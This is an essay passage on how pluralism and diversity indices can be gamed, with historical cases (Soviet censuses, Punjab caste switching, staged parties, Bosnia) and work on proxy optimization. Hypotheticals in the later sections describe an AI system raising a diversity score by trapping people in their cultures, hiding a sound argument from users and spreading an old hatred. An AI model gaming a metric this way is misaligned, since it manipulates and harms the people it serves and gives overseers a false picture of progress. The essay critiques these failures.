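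Someone who used the list as an indicator would have concluded that almost two thirds of the country's nationalities had vanished. They would have been partly right. Slezkine reports that by the end of the decade the government had disbanded most of the small ethnic districts and closed most minority schools. But part of the fall came from reclassifying people who had been a nationality on one list as a subgroup on the next. The total doesn't show how much of the fall was a real loss of institutions and how much was reclassification. A state can also remove a difference from the statistics by no longer asking about it. The Soviet government asked adults about their religion in the 1937 census, found a startling number of believers, and left the question out of the 1939 census, according to *The Lost Census*, on the website Seventeen Moments in Soviet History.

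Hirsch thinks the Bolsheviks wanted to speed up what they saw as the natural progress of tribes into nations and to draw everyone into the revolution. She rejects the common explanation that the whole policy was a way to divide and rule. Slezkine also thinks the Bolsheviks were sincere. In his account, officials in Moscow saw national territories as a concession to old grievances and believed that people would accept socialism sooner in their own language. So the splitting came from ideology, with help from local intellectuals who wanted offices and funding for their own group. The merging at the end comes closer to optimizing a number, but the people doing it were aiming for a low number and feared for their lives.

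### Changing caste to buy land

Relabelling is harder to detect than splitting, because the list of groups stays the same while people move between them. The best measurement comes from colonial Punjab. Around 1900 the British worried that indebted landowners there were losing their land to urban moneylenders. They feared a revolt, especially because they recruited many of their soldiers from the landowning castes. Under the Punjab Alienation of Land Act of 1901, members of castes that the government listed as agricultural could sell or mortgage land only to one another. From 1902 the government also used the list to decide who could receive land in the canal colonies, a vast area of near-desert that it was irrigating. These rules made belonging to a listed caste very valuable in a province where about 90% of people lived in the countryside.

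Officials soon noticed people changing caste. Some individuals gave a new caste name, and sometimes a whole caste applied to change its designation to one on the list. In *Identity Based Policies and Identity Manipulation*, Cassan (2013) used the censuses of 1881 to 1921 to work out how common this was. He followed 86 groups of castes, 24 of which counted as agricultural in at least one district. A caste normally changes size through births and deaths, so a sudden change in its relative growth suggests that people are changing caste.

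The agricultural castes grew more slowly than the others before 1901 and faster afterwards, and the difference between the two growth rates shifted by about 8 percentage points per decade. Epidemics killed millions in those years and might have hit some castes harder, so Cassan also looked at the neighbouring Princely States, where the act didn't apply. Those states had the same epidemics but not the same reversal. Compared with them, the shift in British Punjab was 10 to 13 points. The shift also remained under the deliberately extreme assumption that everyone who moved into British Punjab after 1901 belonged to an agricultural caste and everyone who left did not. Higher birth rates can't explain it either, because in 1911 children under 11 made up a slightly smaller share of the agricultural castes than of the rest.

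Cassan estimates that 656,177 people had switched caste by 1921, or 3.8% of the population of British Punjab and 7.5% of the members of the castes that the act excluded. Switching was up to three times as common in districts whose residents could get land in the canal colonies. He also estimates that switchers obtained between 3.9% and 8.2% of the land that the government distributed. The land estimate is much weaker because the data don't link individual changes of caste to particular plots, and Cassan calls it illustrative.

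A law caused all of this, but the result would hardly have changed a diversity index because the two categories each held about half of the population. If 3.8% of the population moves from one half to the other, the order-2 index falls from 2 to 1.99. Relabelling raises an index only when people move into smaller groups. In the society of 1,000 people, 100 members of the majority who only registered with a community of 50 would raise the index as much as 100 converts. A government could bring this about by giving small communities a tax break, and it might never learn how many of the 100 practised the religion.

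### Parties that belong to their opponents

Staging a group takes only an office, some money and a few people willing to appear on television. The practice was common enough in Russia and Ukraine after the Soviet collapse to have a name, "political technology". Andrew Wilson, a specialist in Ukrainian studies, calls the term a euphemism in *"Virtual politics" in the ex-Soviet bloc*, and his book *Virtual Politics* documents the practice at length. A review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2005) lists among the methods inventing pro-government parties and creating and controlling supposed opposition parties. Derluguian's review, *Machiavellis for Postmoderns*, quotes Wilson on parties and politicians that started as television projects.

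In a talk that the Wilson Center summarized under the title *Virtual Politics and the Corruption of Post-Soviet Democracy*, Wilson gave examples of fake parties from Ukraine's 2006 parliamentary election. An industrial group in the Donbass funded an ecology party, and the oligarch Viktor Pinchuk funded a pro-business party. Several fake parties came close to the 3% of the vote needed to enter parliament. In Belarus's presidential election that year, the real contest was between Alexander Lukashenko and one opposition leader, and two fake candidates split the vote against Lukashenko.

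Political scientists usually count parties with the effective number of parties, which is the order-2 Hill number applied to shares of votes or seats. Suppose a government party and an opposition party each have half the vote, so the effective number is 2. The government's advisers then create two parties that criticize the government in public but take instructions from it in private, and each takes 10% of the total vote from the opposition. The shares are now 50, 30, 10 and 10%, and the effective number has risen by almost 40%, to 2.78, even though competition has decreased. An observer who knew who ran the new parties could count them with the government, which would give shares of 70 and 30% and an effective number of 1.72.

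The fake parties can help the government even if they win no seats. Suppose there are four of them instead, each with 2.5% of the vote, all taken from the opposition. With a 3% threshold, none gets into parliament. The effective number of parties by votes rises from 2 to 2.42. But the government's party, with the same 50% of the vote, now has 56% of the seats, because the voters who chose the fake parties have no representatives. An index based on seats would fall slightly here, to 1.98.

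The people who created or split parties in these cases wanted to win elections and, presumably, to make them look competitive. They had reason to do this without a diversity index. If foreign donors or investors began to reward a high effective number of parties, they would already have the staff and experience to raise it.

A staged party's voters may be sincere. Someone might vote for an ecology party because a local river is polluted, but the party can't fight for the river if its sponsor owns the factory polluting it. A survey of voters would therefore find real differences of opinion, and researchers would have to examine the party's accounts to discover that those voters had no independent representation.

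### Groups with no members

Software can raise a group's count without involving the group's members. Wikipedia's main portal arranges its language editions by number of articles, and one of the largest by that count is in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. It has about six million articles, nearly as many as the English edition. A program called Lsjbot wrote most of them from databases of species and places. Its author, the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson, also used it to add articles to the Swedish edition and the edition in Waray, another Philippine language. No law or index required this, and a reader who looks up a beetle in Cebuano can now find an article. But the number of articles mostly reflects the size of the databases Lsjbot used, so it is a poor measure of how much Cebuano speakers contribute to the world's knowledge.

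With machine translation, anyone can do something similar in a language they don't speak. In September 2025 the journalist Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* on small Wikipedias that had filled up with machine-translated text. Volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40 to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteer who took over the Greenlandic edition began by deleting almost everything in it. For a small language, Wikipedia is often one of the largest collections of text on the internet, so developers train translation systems on it, and new systems learn the mistakes of earlier ones. Here the simulated group harms the real one, because a Greenlander who wants to read or learn the language online gets a bad imitation of it.

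Simulating a group's opinions is easier still. A researcher can tell a language model to answer as a blind person or as a young Black woman, and some researchers have proposed using such personas instead of human participants. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested the idea in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, with four language models, 16 demographic identities and 3,200 human participants. The models' answers tended to be closer to what outsiders say about a group than to what its members say about themselves. The simulated members of a group also differed from one another less than the real members did.

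The way developers train these models plausibly causes both faults. Most text doesn't state who wrote it, so when a group is named in the training data, the text often comes from outsiders talking about that group. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which makes a model less likely to express the views of a minority within a minority group. Wang and her colleagues think that better prompts and sampling can reduce the harm, and that simulation may be acceptable when it supplements human participants.

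Companies can easily create more of these personas. If a company presents answers from 100 simulated communities and an index treats each as wholly distinct, the effective number is 100. If the index accounts for similarity and the answers have an average similarity of 0.9, the effective number is 1.11. Even with this correction, the index misses the flattening of opinion within communities, because it counts each community as a single type. A company that asked one persona per community could get a full score even if every simulated Catholic would give the same answer.

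### When an invented group becomes real

So far it has been fairly easy to say which groups were manufactured, but it gets much harder after a few decades. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Making Up People* (1986) that some kinds of people come into existence together with the category for them. He starts from the idea that people act under descriptions. Nobody can decide to become a Carmelite nun in a society that has never heard of nuns, whatever their temperament. Once someone introduces a new description of a kind of person, people can choose to be that kind of person, resist it or organize their lives around it. Microbes can't respond this way because they don't know how biologists classify them.

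One of Hacking's examples is multiple personality. After doctors began to describe it as a disorder in the nineteenth century, more patients appeared whose behaviour fitted the description. He thought that experts impose a label and the people who bear it change what it means, as gay people did with the category "homosexual", which doctors and lawyers had developed. He also doubted that one general account could cover every category, because each has its own history.

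In the Soviet census, people who might have called themselves Tajik-Uzbek had to choose Tajik or Uzbek, a choice that Hirsch says had profound consequences for their lives. From the early 1930s, internal passports recorded each citizen's nationality. Slezkine writes that people could change their name or registered address but not that entry. Jobs and school places depended on it. Officials even treated the existence of a Nagaibak district as proof that the Nagaibak were a separate nationality from the Tatars. This reasoning was circular, but a child who grows up with a district, a school and a passport entry may come to have a nationality that the grandparents would not have recognized.

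Something similar may have happened in Punjab. The census officials did not administer the land act, so nobody could get land by misleading them. Cassan therefore thinks his figure is too low. It could also mean that some of the people who switched had come to see the new caste as their own. Perhaps they had married into it, or had children who knew no other. Cassan says his data can't show whether people changed their identity or only manipulated it, and after 20 years the difference may not have been clear to the people themselves.

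Official classification doesn't always create a lasting group. Soviet ethnographers and officials abolished the category Sart, used for settled Muslims of Central Asia, and replaced it with Uzbek and Tajik, each backed by a republic. But many village-level units left almost no trace once Moscow stopped funding them, and fake parties rarely last after their money runs out. Schools, courts, marriages or a common grievance seem to help a group last because they make people do things together over a long period, which a line on a form can't do alone.

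### Does the origin matter?

One could argue that a group's origins are irrelevant, because the definition of pluralism doesn't concern who invented a way of life or why. Almost every nation, church and profession exists partly because somebody drew a border or founded an order for their own reasons. If a swindler starts a religion to avoid taxes, and two centuries later its members run hospitals and refuse to fight in wars, their convictions are as real as anyone's. A government that dissolved the church because of its founder would destroy a real difference.

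I think this is right about the worth of an established group, but origin still matters in other ways. It matters as evidence, because we learn less from a new community's registration when council seats depend on the number of communities. It matters if the sponsor is still in charge, as with the ecology party and its sincere voters. And it matters if one source founds many groups, because we want pluralism partly because different groups make different mistakes. If they all got their ideas about medicine or child-rearing from the same founder, they may all be wrong together.

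Suppose a city asks an AI system to raise its number of communities. The system studies which residents are lonely and what they enjoy, then founds a society for them. It writes the society's songs and chooses the 40 founding members so that they will get along. Members switch off their screens at dusk, eat together on Wednesdays and settle quarrels through a mediator chosen by lot. In the first month, the group is plainly manufactured. Ten years later, some members have married each other, others have turned down jobs that required evening work, and most say the society is the best thing in their lives.

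Under the definition, the society has become part of the city's pluralism, because its members would have to live differently if it disappeared, and they would mind. Their suppers are no less real because an AI system founded the society to meet a quota. The system may have designed it to be irresistible, which might worry us, but human founders also try to make people want to stay, and members may have good reasons for loving something that suits them so well.

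Before counting the society as an independent group, one would want to know whether its members still want it once they know why it exists, whether it would carry on if the city switched the system off, and whether members could change the songs or drop the rule about screens against the system's advice. If the answers are yes, the society's origin is no longer a reason to doubt its independence. If the system still writes every song and picks every mediator, the members have a real attachment to something they don't control, and a second society run by the same system would add less to pluralism than its separate name suggests.

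Where the 40 members came from also matters. If they all belonged to the community of 600, the order-2 index rises from 2.41 to 2.70 and the other communities stay the same size. If they came from one of the communities of 50, the count also rises from 5 to 6 and the index rises very slightly, but only ten people are left to maintain that community's schools and courts. The official would record progress in both cases. So even if the society is rightly counted as a real community, it can be wrong to reward the system for founding it. A system that earns a point for each new society has an incentive to keep founding them, and the lonely people it invites may be the last members of an older community.

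## Real differences kept up at people's expense

Suppose that, in the society of 1,000 people, 40 of the 50 members of one community want to join the majority. If they go, the order-2 index falls from 2.41 to 2.16. An official can keep it at 2.41 by making it hard for them to leave, perhaps by refusing their children places in the majority's schools. The community's customs really do differ from everyone else's in ways that matter, and its members practise them every day, but 40 of them would rather live differently.

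Better measurement doesn't solve this problem. A good similarity table can expose a split community, and an audit can expose a staged party, but a community kept distinct at its members' expense would pass any such check because its differences are real. A more accurate index would give officials a stronger incentive to maintain those differences.

### What pluralism is good for

What we lose when an official does this depends on why we wanted pluralism. One reason is that it helps people correct mistakes, because groups that farm, heal or raise children in different ways can compare their results. Charles Taylor, in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), argues that we should presume everyone can learn something important from any culture that has shaped whole societies over a long period. He calls this a starting hypothesis, which only studying the culture can confirm.

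Pluralism also matters to the people whose ways of life make it up. Taylor quotes John Stuart Mill's view that a sensible person's way of arranging his life is best simply "because it is his own mode". Taylor thinks nobody works out such a way of life alone. We learn to understand ourselves by talking with people who matter to us, and we can enjoy some good things only with them. For example, a woman who wants to keep her grandmother's festivals needs neighbours who keep them too.

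Pluralism also lets people who disagree live in peace. If a state tolerates several religions, their followers don't have to fight a war to keep practicing them. This is a reason to tolerate disagreement, but not to want more of it. If two churches merge because their members have come to agree, the country is no less peaceful than before.

### Five hundred unchanging cultures

An AI system administers a region with 500 cultures of 10,000 people each. Its task is to keep the order-2 index at 500, counting any two cultures as wholly different. It runs the job exchange, the housing office and the schools, and uses them to keep people in their cultures without locking anyone in. When a young man from a fishing culture looks for work in the city, the system shows him high rents and few vacancies. An application to convert takes eleven months, and couples who marry within their culture get a house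 sooner.

The system has a strong incentive to do this because ordinary migration can sharply lower the index. If a fifth of the people in every other culture moved to the same popular one, that culture would grow to 1,008,000 people and the others would shrink to 8,000 each. The index would fall from 500 to about 24, even though all 500 cultures would still exist and 8,000 people are enough to keep up schools, courts and festivals.

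With the obstacles in place, the index stays at 500 every year. But the people who would have left now live by customs that are no longer their own in Mill's sense, and those who would have stayed anyway can't tell whether their neighbours stay out of conviction. The region also becomes worse at correcting its mistakes, because people who discover that another culture does something better can hardly act on it.

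One could reply that people who leave a culture don't always choose freely either. If employers hire only speakers of the largest language, parents may stop teaching their children their own language, and it may die out even though nearly all its speakers wanted to keep it. This is a good argument for making it easier to stay, for example by funding schools and creating jobs in the small language, but not for making it harder to leave. Some policies make staying easier and leaving harder at once, and philosophers have argued about one such case for more than thirty years.

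### Taylor and Habermas on cultural survival

Taylor describes laws in Quebec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province, that stopped French speakers and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and banned commercial signs in any language other than French. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the ban on signs but said Quebec could reasonably have required French on every sign alongside any other language.

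Taylor defends the aim behind such laws, which French Canadians call *la survivance*. He says Quebec's policies are meant to make sure that a future community will want to speak French, which goes further than keeping French available, as a resource like clean air, for anyone who wants it. Such policies "actively seek to create members of the community".

Taylor's best argument is that people can pursue some goods only in common, which makes these goods a proper matter for public policy. A single family can't keep a language alive, and if every family sensibly chooses an English school for its own children, all of them may lose a language they would have voted to keep. He thinks a society with a strong reason may restrict lesser freedoms, such as the choice of language on a shop sign, but must never infringe fundamental rights such as liberty, free speech and the free practice of religion.

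The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied in *Multiculturalism*, a collection built around Taylor's essay, that protecting ways of life should serve the people who live them and must not become a "preservation of species by administrative means". A biologist can save a species of frog by protecting its pond, but a tradition normally survives by convincing the people who grow up in it. Habermas argues that they can make it their own only if they are free to reject it, and that a state that guaranteed its survival would take away this freedom. He adds that cultures last by changing, often in response to critics and to people who leave.

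This objection applies directly to diversity indices, since many of the formulas come from ecology. Leinster and Meckes could discuss adding or removing a species of pine without considering preferences, because pines have none. A government that uses the same formula for communities needs to find out separately what their members want, because the formula doesn't measure that.

In practice, Taylor and Habermas differ less than this suggests. In *Multiculturalism and the Liberal State* (1995), Habermas says that individual rights to cultural membership would justify almost all the protections and subsidies that Taylor wants for French Canadians. They disagree about whether a state may aim at the culture's survival. If the subsidies exist for the sake of individuals, as Habermas thinks, those individuals may accept them and still abandon the culture.

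In his essay in *Multiculturalism*, K. Anthony Appiah imagines paying a group of unrelated people to carry on French Canadian culture on an island in the South Pacific. An index that counted cultures would record this as a complete success, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone in Quebec, because French Canadians want their own descendants to carry on the culture.

Appiah doubts that one generation has the right to impose its way of life on the next, just as he doubts that parents have the right to insist on an arranged marriage their daughter resists. But he points out that children have no ready-made self that would emerge if adults left them alone. Adults have to teach them some values, and can to some extent shape them into people who will want to keep the culture.

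This makes Habermas's test harder to apply. The system with 500 cultures could remove every obstacle to leaving, so that everyone was free to say no, and still score 500 if its schools brought up children who never wanted to leave. Appiah wants the state to protect children's growing autonomy against their parents, churches and communities. Here, the children would need protection from the system that runs the schools.

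### Kukathas and the freedom to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues for leaving cultural groups alone as long as their members can leave, a position he develops in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He rejects the view, which he attributes to Taylor among others in *Liberalism and Multiculturalism* (1998), that these groups' claims require a complex and nuanced answer. *The Liberal Archipelago* compares a liberal society to a sea with many small islands. Each island is an association that sets its own rules and may enforce them on its members, even if the rules are illiberal. Anyone who won't follow them leaves or faces exclusion.

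Norton's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021) explains why this might appeal to people who don't care about freedom. Freedom of association lets them live according to their conscience, whether or not they chose their beliefs. Kukathas gives groups no special cultural rights, so a group can't demand that the state preserve it. His view therefore rules out an optimizer that decides how many islands there should be. If 300 of the 500 cultures emptied because their members preferred to live elsewhere, his state would have no reason to interfere.

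The main weakness is in what counts as being able to leave. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's wish to protect conscience but argue that people need the capabilities that make leaving possible, as well as a right not to be coerced. A woman of thirty who speaks only her community's language, owns nothing and has never signed a contract can leave only in theory. The same is true of the young man to whom the job exchange shows few vacancies.

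To give her those capabilities, someone has to teach girls the majority's language, perhaps against their community's wishes. The state is then deciding what children on the island learn, which Kukathas would want to avoid. But if freedom to leave requires only that nobody uses force, people in the 500 cultures already have it.

### An argument that nobody hears

People can also reduce the diversity of views without leaving their communities, by coming to agree after hearing a good argument. Suppose a country is split evenly among four views about whether children should inherit their parents' debts. An AI system that advises everyone there gets a reward for the diversity of their views. It works out an argument, from premises that nearly everyone accepts, that children should not inherit debts. It predicts that 85% of people would agree after hearing the argument, and that 5% would hold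 each of the other three views. The order-2 index would fall from 4 to 1.37, so the system never mentions the argument and changes the subject when a user gets close to it.

The index still reads 4. Every community keeps its schools and festivals, the system has told no lies, and people sincerely hold all four views. But if the argument is sound, three quarters of these people are wrong about something important and have lost the chance to find out, while children still pay for their parents' bad harvests. Different views help people correct mistakes only if people can hear the arguments and change their minds. A laboratory that hid results from its researchers to keep their hypotheses diverse would defeat the purpose of that diversity.

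An AI system has good reason to be careful with such an argument, which may contain a mistake that neither the system nor its users can see. If everyone consults the system, it could spread the mistake to the whole country, in a process similar to the feedback loop that *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes. But a system trying to prevent this would show the argument to critics first and publish it with the best objections. A system that maximizes diversity would choose arguments for their effect on diversity, whether or not they were sound, so it would publish a bad argument that split the largest camp in two.

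A chatbot rewarded for Overton coverage has a weaker incentive of the same kind. It can earn the full reward by presenting four views side by side, with nothing extra for explaining that one of them rests on a mistake.

### A hatred that was dying out

Two peoples share a valley where their great-grandparents fought a war. Of the inhabitants, 4% still hate the other people and want to drive them out. The rest are split evenly between two peaceful outlooks, which have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to the hatred. The table gives the order-2 index that accounts for similarity, assuming the two peaceful outlooks stay equal in size.

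| Share of people who hold the hatred | Index |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.11 |
| 4% | 1.20 |
| 30% | 1.88 |
| 47% | 2.11 |

The last row shows the highest possible score. Removing a middle community can raise this index, because that community resembles its neighbours. Spreading a hatred also raises it, because the hatred is unlike anything else.

An AI system maximizing this index could raise it by spreading hatred that already exists, without inventing any opinions. It could recommend the old war songs to the great-grandchildren of the people who sang them, find an editor for the last newspaper that prints lists of grievances, and introduce isolated people who share the hatred to one another. The index would rise towards 2.11 as the hatred spread, but people would lose the safety that had let them live side by side, and some would stop walking home alone.

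A designer might try to prevent this by taking hatreds off the list of viewpoints. Somebody then has to decide which views are hatreds, and a majority may call a minority hateful just for complaining about the majority. That risk is a serious objection to suppressing views, but not a reason to spread them. People in the valley can tolerate the remaining 4% without recruiting others to replace them. Taylor and Habermas set limits even on tolerance. Taylor says liberalism must draw a line at incitement to assassination, and Habermas thinks a constitution can't tolerate ways of life based on dogmas that leave no room for reasonable disagreement.

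### Bosnia's three constituent peoples

A state can also fix its groups by law out of fear that an old conflict will return. The Dayton agreement of 1995, which ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina, divided the country into two largely self-governing entities: the Federation, which Bosniaks and Croats share, and Republika Srpska, the Serb entity. The constitution names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples". The presidency has one member from each, and only members of these peoples can sit in the House of Peoples, one of parliament's two chambers.

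If we count its members by which of the three peoples they belong to, the presidency has an effective number of exactly 3 after every election, the maximum for three seats. Because the rule fixes this number, nobody can use it to detect changes in the society. It would still be 3 if half the country stopped identifying with any of the three peoples.

The rule also excludes citizens who belong to none of the three groups. Two of them, the Roma representative Dervo Sejdić and the Jewish community leader Jakob Finci, challenged it at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the court's Grand Chamber ruled that barring such citizens from standing for the presidency and the House of Peoples was discriminatory. GLOBALCIT's report on the judgment, *European Court of Human Rights rules against Bosnia and Herzegovina*, described the hope that the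 ruling would break the deadlock over constitutional reform.

The ruling has not done so. Later judgments have extended the state's obligations to members of the three peoples who live in the "wrong" entity, according to a statement by a group of Bosniak intellectuals in RTV SLON's *BiH i dalje ne provodi presude Suda u Strasbourgu*. For instance, a Serb living in the Federation can't stand for the Serb seat in the presidency.

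The Council of Europe was still supervising the case in 2026 and last examined it in March, according to EIN's *Overview of Rule 9 Submissions* (2026). On 30 October its commission against racism and intolerance published conclusions based on information up to 25 March. East Journal's *BOSNIA* reports that the commission found modest progress but no structural reform. In November a new presidency took office, again with one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, according to ABC Color's *Asume funciones la presidencia tripartita de Bosnia-Herzegovina elegida en octubre* (2026).

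### How categories become locked in

Changing the constitution requires a two-thirds majority in parliament, and some of the politicians whose votes are needed benefit from the deadlock. Dnevni avaz's *Šesnaest godina političkog ping-ponga* describes how this works with the Croat seat in the presidency, which Željko Komšić repeatedly won with Bosniak votes. In the newspaper's account, his legitimacy rests on keeping the present system while claiming to defend a civic principle against ethnic division. The largest Croat party, the HDZ, wants a guarantee that only Croat voters choose the Croat member, and gains support by warning that Croats are under threat. The main reform being pushed would therefore tie the seat more closely to ethnicity, which would not help Sejdić or Finci.

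The categories also affect new offices. Bosnia needs a chief negotiator before it can start talks on joining the European Union, and European Western Balkans' *Constitutional Court calls for Law on Chief Negotiator* (2026) reports that existing rules and political agreements lead people to expect that a Serb will get the post. An official of the main Serb party said it belonged to Republika Srpska and the Serb people because Republika Srpska held neither of the other two main posts for European integration. In March, the Constitutional Court annulled an appointment procedure that only one chamber had approved and gave parliament six months to regulate the matter. ABC Color reported in November that the talks still hadn't started, partly because politicians couldn't agree on a negotiator.

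In parts of the Federation, Croat and Bosniak pupils attend "two schools under one roof", where they follow different curricula in separate rooms or shifts. According to East Journal, this began as a temporary arrangement to encourage displaced families to return. It has survived pupils' protests, which began in Jajce about ten years ago. Four schools in Central Bosnia Canton left the system in 2025/26, but only because there were too few children to keep the Croatian-language schools open. An index that counted curricula in each building would fall there by the same amount as if the pupils had won the right to learn together.

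A pluralism metric can lock in its own categories, even though people often propose such metrics as a defence against lock-in. An AI system that maximizes diversity over a list of religions, peoples and outlooks from 2026 will preserve the differences that mattered to whoever wrote the list. If people blend two of the listed traditions, the score may fall, and a new way of life adds nothing to the score because it isn't on the list. Fifty years later, the society could have a perfect score and all its old groups at full strength, but be unable to change.

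Revising the list would help, but it would also let people add groups just to raise the count. A fixed list prevents this, but it can't be updated as differences change. Revising it every ten years reduces this problem, but whoever controls the revisions still decides which new differences count. Official classification can also help create the groups it describes, as the Soviet census showed.

### The argument from peace

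Defenders of Bosnia's rules can reply that the rules helped to end a war. People who have just fought over who will rule them are unlikely to trust a promise of majority voting, and a guaranteed seat gives each side some assurance that the others won't dominate it. In Sejdić and Finci, Judge Bonello agreed with the majority about non-discrimination in principle but voted against finding a violation (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bonello*, 2009). He warned that the two cases might look like the simplest the court had faced and still be among the more insidious.

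The fear of domination hasn't disappeared. When the Serb member, Željka Cvijanović, took office in November 2026, she called it unacceptable for one people to dominate the other two. The rules can also protect Bosniaks and Croats. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ustavni sud BiH* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Court rejected a draft constitution for Republika Srpska that would have defined the entity as the state of the Serb people. The draft would also have abolished the entity's Council of Peoples and the vice-presidencies held by the other two peoples.

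The reserved seats were only part of the settlement, so their contribution to the peace is hard to judge. Foreign troops also helped keep the peace, and a European force that took over from NATO in 2004 still guarantees the country's security. But the leaders who signed the agreement might well have refused to without the seats. If so, accepting some unfairness to people outside the three peoples was probably better than letting the war continue.

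This argument is weaker as a reason to keep the exclusion for more than thirty years. The judgment didn't require Bosnia to abandon power-sharing, and a constitution can limit domination without barring anyone from office. For example, it could let any citizen, including Sejdić and Finci, stand for the presidency but forbid two members from the same people. One of the three peoples might sometimes have no member, but it could keep a veto over decisions that threatened its vital interests. Its leaders might still find this too risky, depending partly on whether they trusted the veto.

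## Whether any pluralism measure can survive strong optimization

A model that pads its answers with irrelevant text and an administrator that keeps people in the cultures they were born into make very different mistakes. In both cases, though, the score leaves something out, and the optimizer gives that thing up to raise the score. A pessimist could argue that this will happen to every pluralism metric:

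1. Every metric leaves out something that matters.
2. An optimizer can trade what the metric leaves out for a higher score.
3. Under enough optimization pressure, it will.

If all of this is true, strong optimization of any pluralism metric eventually damages something that matters.

Many metrics of pluralism miss part of pluralism itself, such as the difference between a conviction and a turn of phrase. Even a perfect measure of pluralism would omit safety, truth and people's freedom to leave their community. Those could be added, but the formula would then have to measure everything people value, and nobody knows how to write that down.

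The claim about trading is less secure. For example, a ministry whose only power is to fund schools that parents choose freely can't raise the index by trapping anyone. The claim about pressure can also fail, depending on how much money and time real and fake improvements require. An optimizer may run out of either while real improvements still take less than fake ones.

### Buying real and cosmetic difference

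Suppose a city has a budget of 100 units and measures pluralism as V + C, where V is real difference and C is cosmetic variation. A point of V costs 5 units, because it takes schools, courts and people's time, while a point of C costs 1 unit. The optimizer spends the whole budget on C and scores 100, leaving V at 0, although the same money could have bought 20 points of V.

If the score is √V + √C, each further point of either kind adds less than the one before, so the optimizer buys some of both. At the best split, the last unit of money adds the same amount to the score whichever way the city spends it, which happens when C is 25 times V. The budget then gives 5V + 25V = 100, so V is 3.3 and C is 83.3. The city protects some real difference, but only a sixth of what it could afford.

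The city's statisticians might be able to recognize most cosmetic variation and give it only partial credit. The table shows how much real difference the optimizer produces if each point of C counts as a fraction of a point in either formula.

| Credit for a cosmetic point | Cost of a cosmetic point | V, simple sum | V, square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 20 | 11.4 |
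| 0.15 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.3 |

The third row shows that a measure using the simple sum can work without being perfect. The optimizer produces only real difference once the credit for a cosmetic point falls below one fifth, the ratio of the resources needed for a cosmetic point to those needed for a real one. In the last row, cosmetic variation takes a hundredth of the resources it did before, and the same measure fails completely. The credit would have to fall below 0.002 to prevent this.

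A strong optimizer may change the prices in this way. A language model can write a hundred versions of a leaflet for little more than the price of one. It can also make some kinds of real difference cheaper, for example by translating schoolbooks into a small language, and if both prices fell equally, the city would get more for its money. But real difference needs people to live by it for years, so I expect its price to fall more slowly.

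### What surviving could mean

Whether a pluralism measure survives strong optimization depends on the standard we set. We could require that a rise in the score never come with a loss of actual pluralism. We could require only that optimizing the measure leave us better off, on balance, than before. Or we could accept that the measure will fail and require that the failure be visible enough that someone notices in time to stop.

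The first demand is much stricter than it looks. A perfect optimizer of the simple sum, in the third row of the table, reaches the best possible result, but the sum can still be misleading along the way. A city with 10 points of V and no C scores 10, while one with 9 points of V and 10 of C scores 10.5. An official who moved a city from the first state to the second would report progress even though real difference had fallen.

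Whether optimization leaves the city better off than before depends on the starting point as well as the measure. With the square-root score and full credit for cosmetic points, optimization raises V to 3.3 if the city starts with 2 points of V, 10 of C and most of its budget unspent. If the city starts with 10 points of V and 50 of C, optimization lowers V to 3.3, even though the score rises by about 7%.

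### When the score leaves out a whole attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed the pessimist's worry mathematically. In their model, a list of attributes describes the world, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum level. The optimizer's score depends on only some of the attributes.

If the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score is provably at its floor. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score. The score would then increase, so the state couldn't have been final.

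Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a company that recommends content and cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with 5 points for each. They have the company optimize two attributes at a time, and every pair eventually leaves it worse off than at the start. If a regulator instead made the company maximize content diversity alone, and no attribute could go below zero, diversity would reach 10 and the other three would fall to zero, for a total of half what was possible.

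Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimization can push people's overall utility below any given level. For this to happen, going far enough in any direction must become either impossible or bad, and some attribute the measure omits must have a low enough minimum. The first condition typically holds when further gains in an attribute become less valuable or harder to achieve.

The model fits the region with 500 cultures well. The index there measures diversity accurately but omits freedom to leave, and the administrator can trade one for the other. The model fits cosmetic variation less well, because the score in the city's budget includes real difference but also counts something worthless. The theorem about omitted attributes therefore doesn't cover that case, and V stays above zero with the square-root score.

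Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* raises two objections to the harsher result. First, the theorem shows only that optimization would be terrible if the floors were low enough, and they might not be. A floor is the lowest level to which a neglected good can fall. Neth imagines a society that cares about happiness and beauty, where each further point of either takes rapidly more resources. If it maximizes happiness alone, it ends with about 4.25 points of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for a society that started with 3 points of each, but a slight gain for one that started with 2 points of each.

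His other objection is that the theorem's conditions rule out any scale of value with a limit to how bad things can get. Optimizing the wrong score can do harm on such a scale too, so those conditions don't explain why the harm occurs.

A defender of pluralism metrics could use both objections, but Neth's own conclusion is pessimistic. He replaces the conditions with a weaker one, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor now and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. If Actual Balance holds and the optimizer reaches a final state, that state must be worse than the starting state.

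For pluralism, we can check this condition one attribute at a time. I think freedom to leave meets it, because people in most countries have some of it now, and a world in which nobody could leave their community would be worse than ours however many communities it had. Other attributes, such as the beauty of shop signs, don't clearly meet it. If a score left that out and optimization made every sign ugly, a large gain in real pluralism could easily outweigh the loss. So the pessimist is right about scores that omit something vital, but has no general argument about scores that omit only small things.

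Neth also points out that these results concern the long run, so we can't use them to predict how fast the harm arrives. A government with an election in four years may never get near the final state, but a training run that makes thousands of adjustments a day might.
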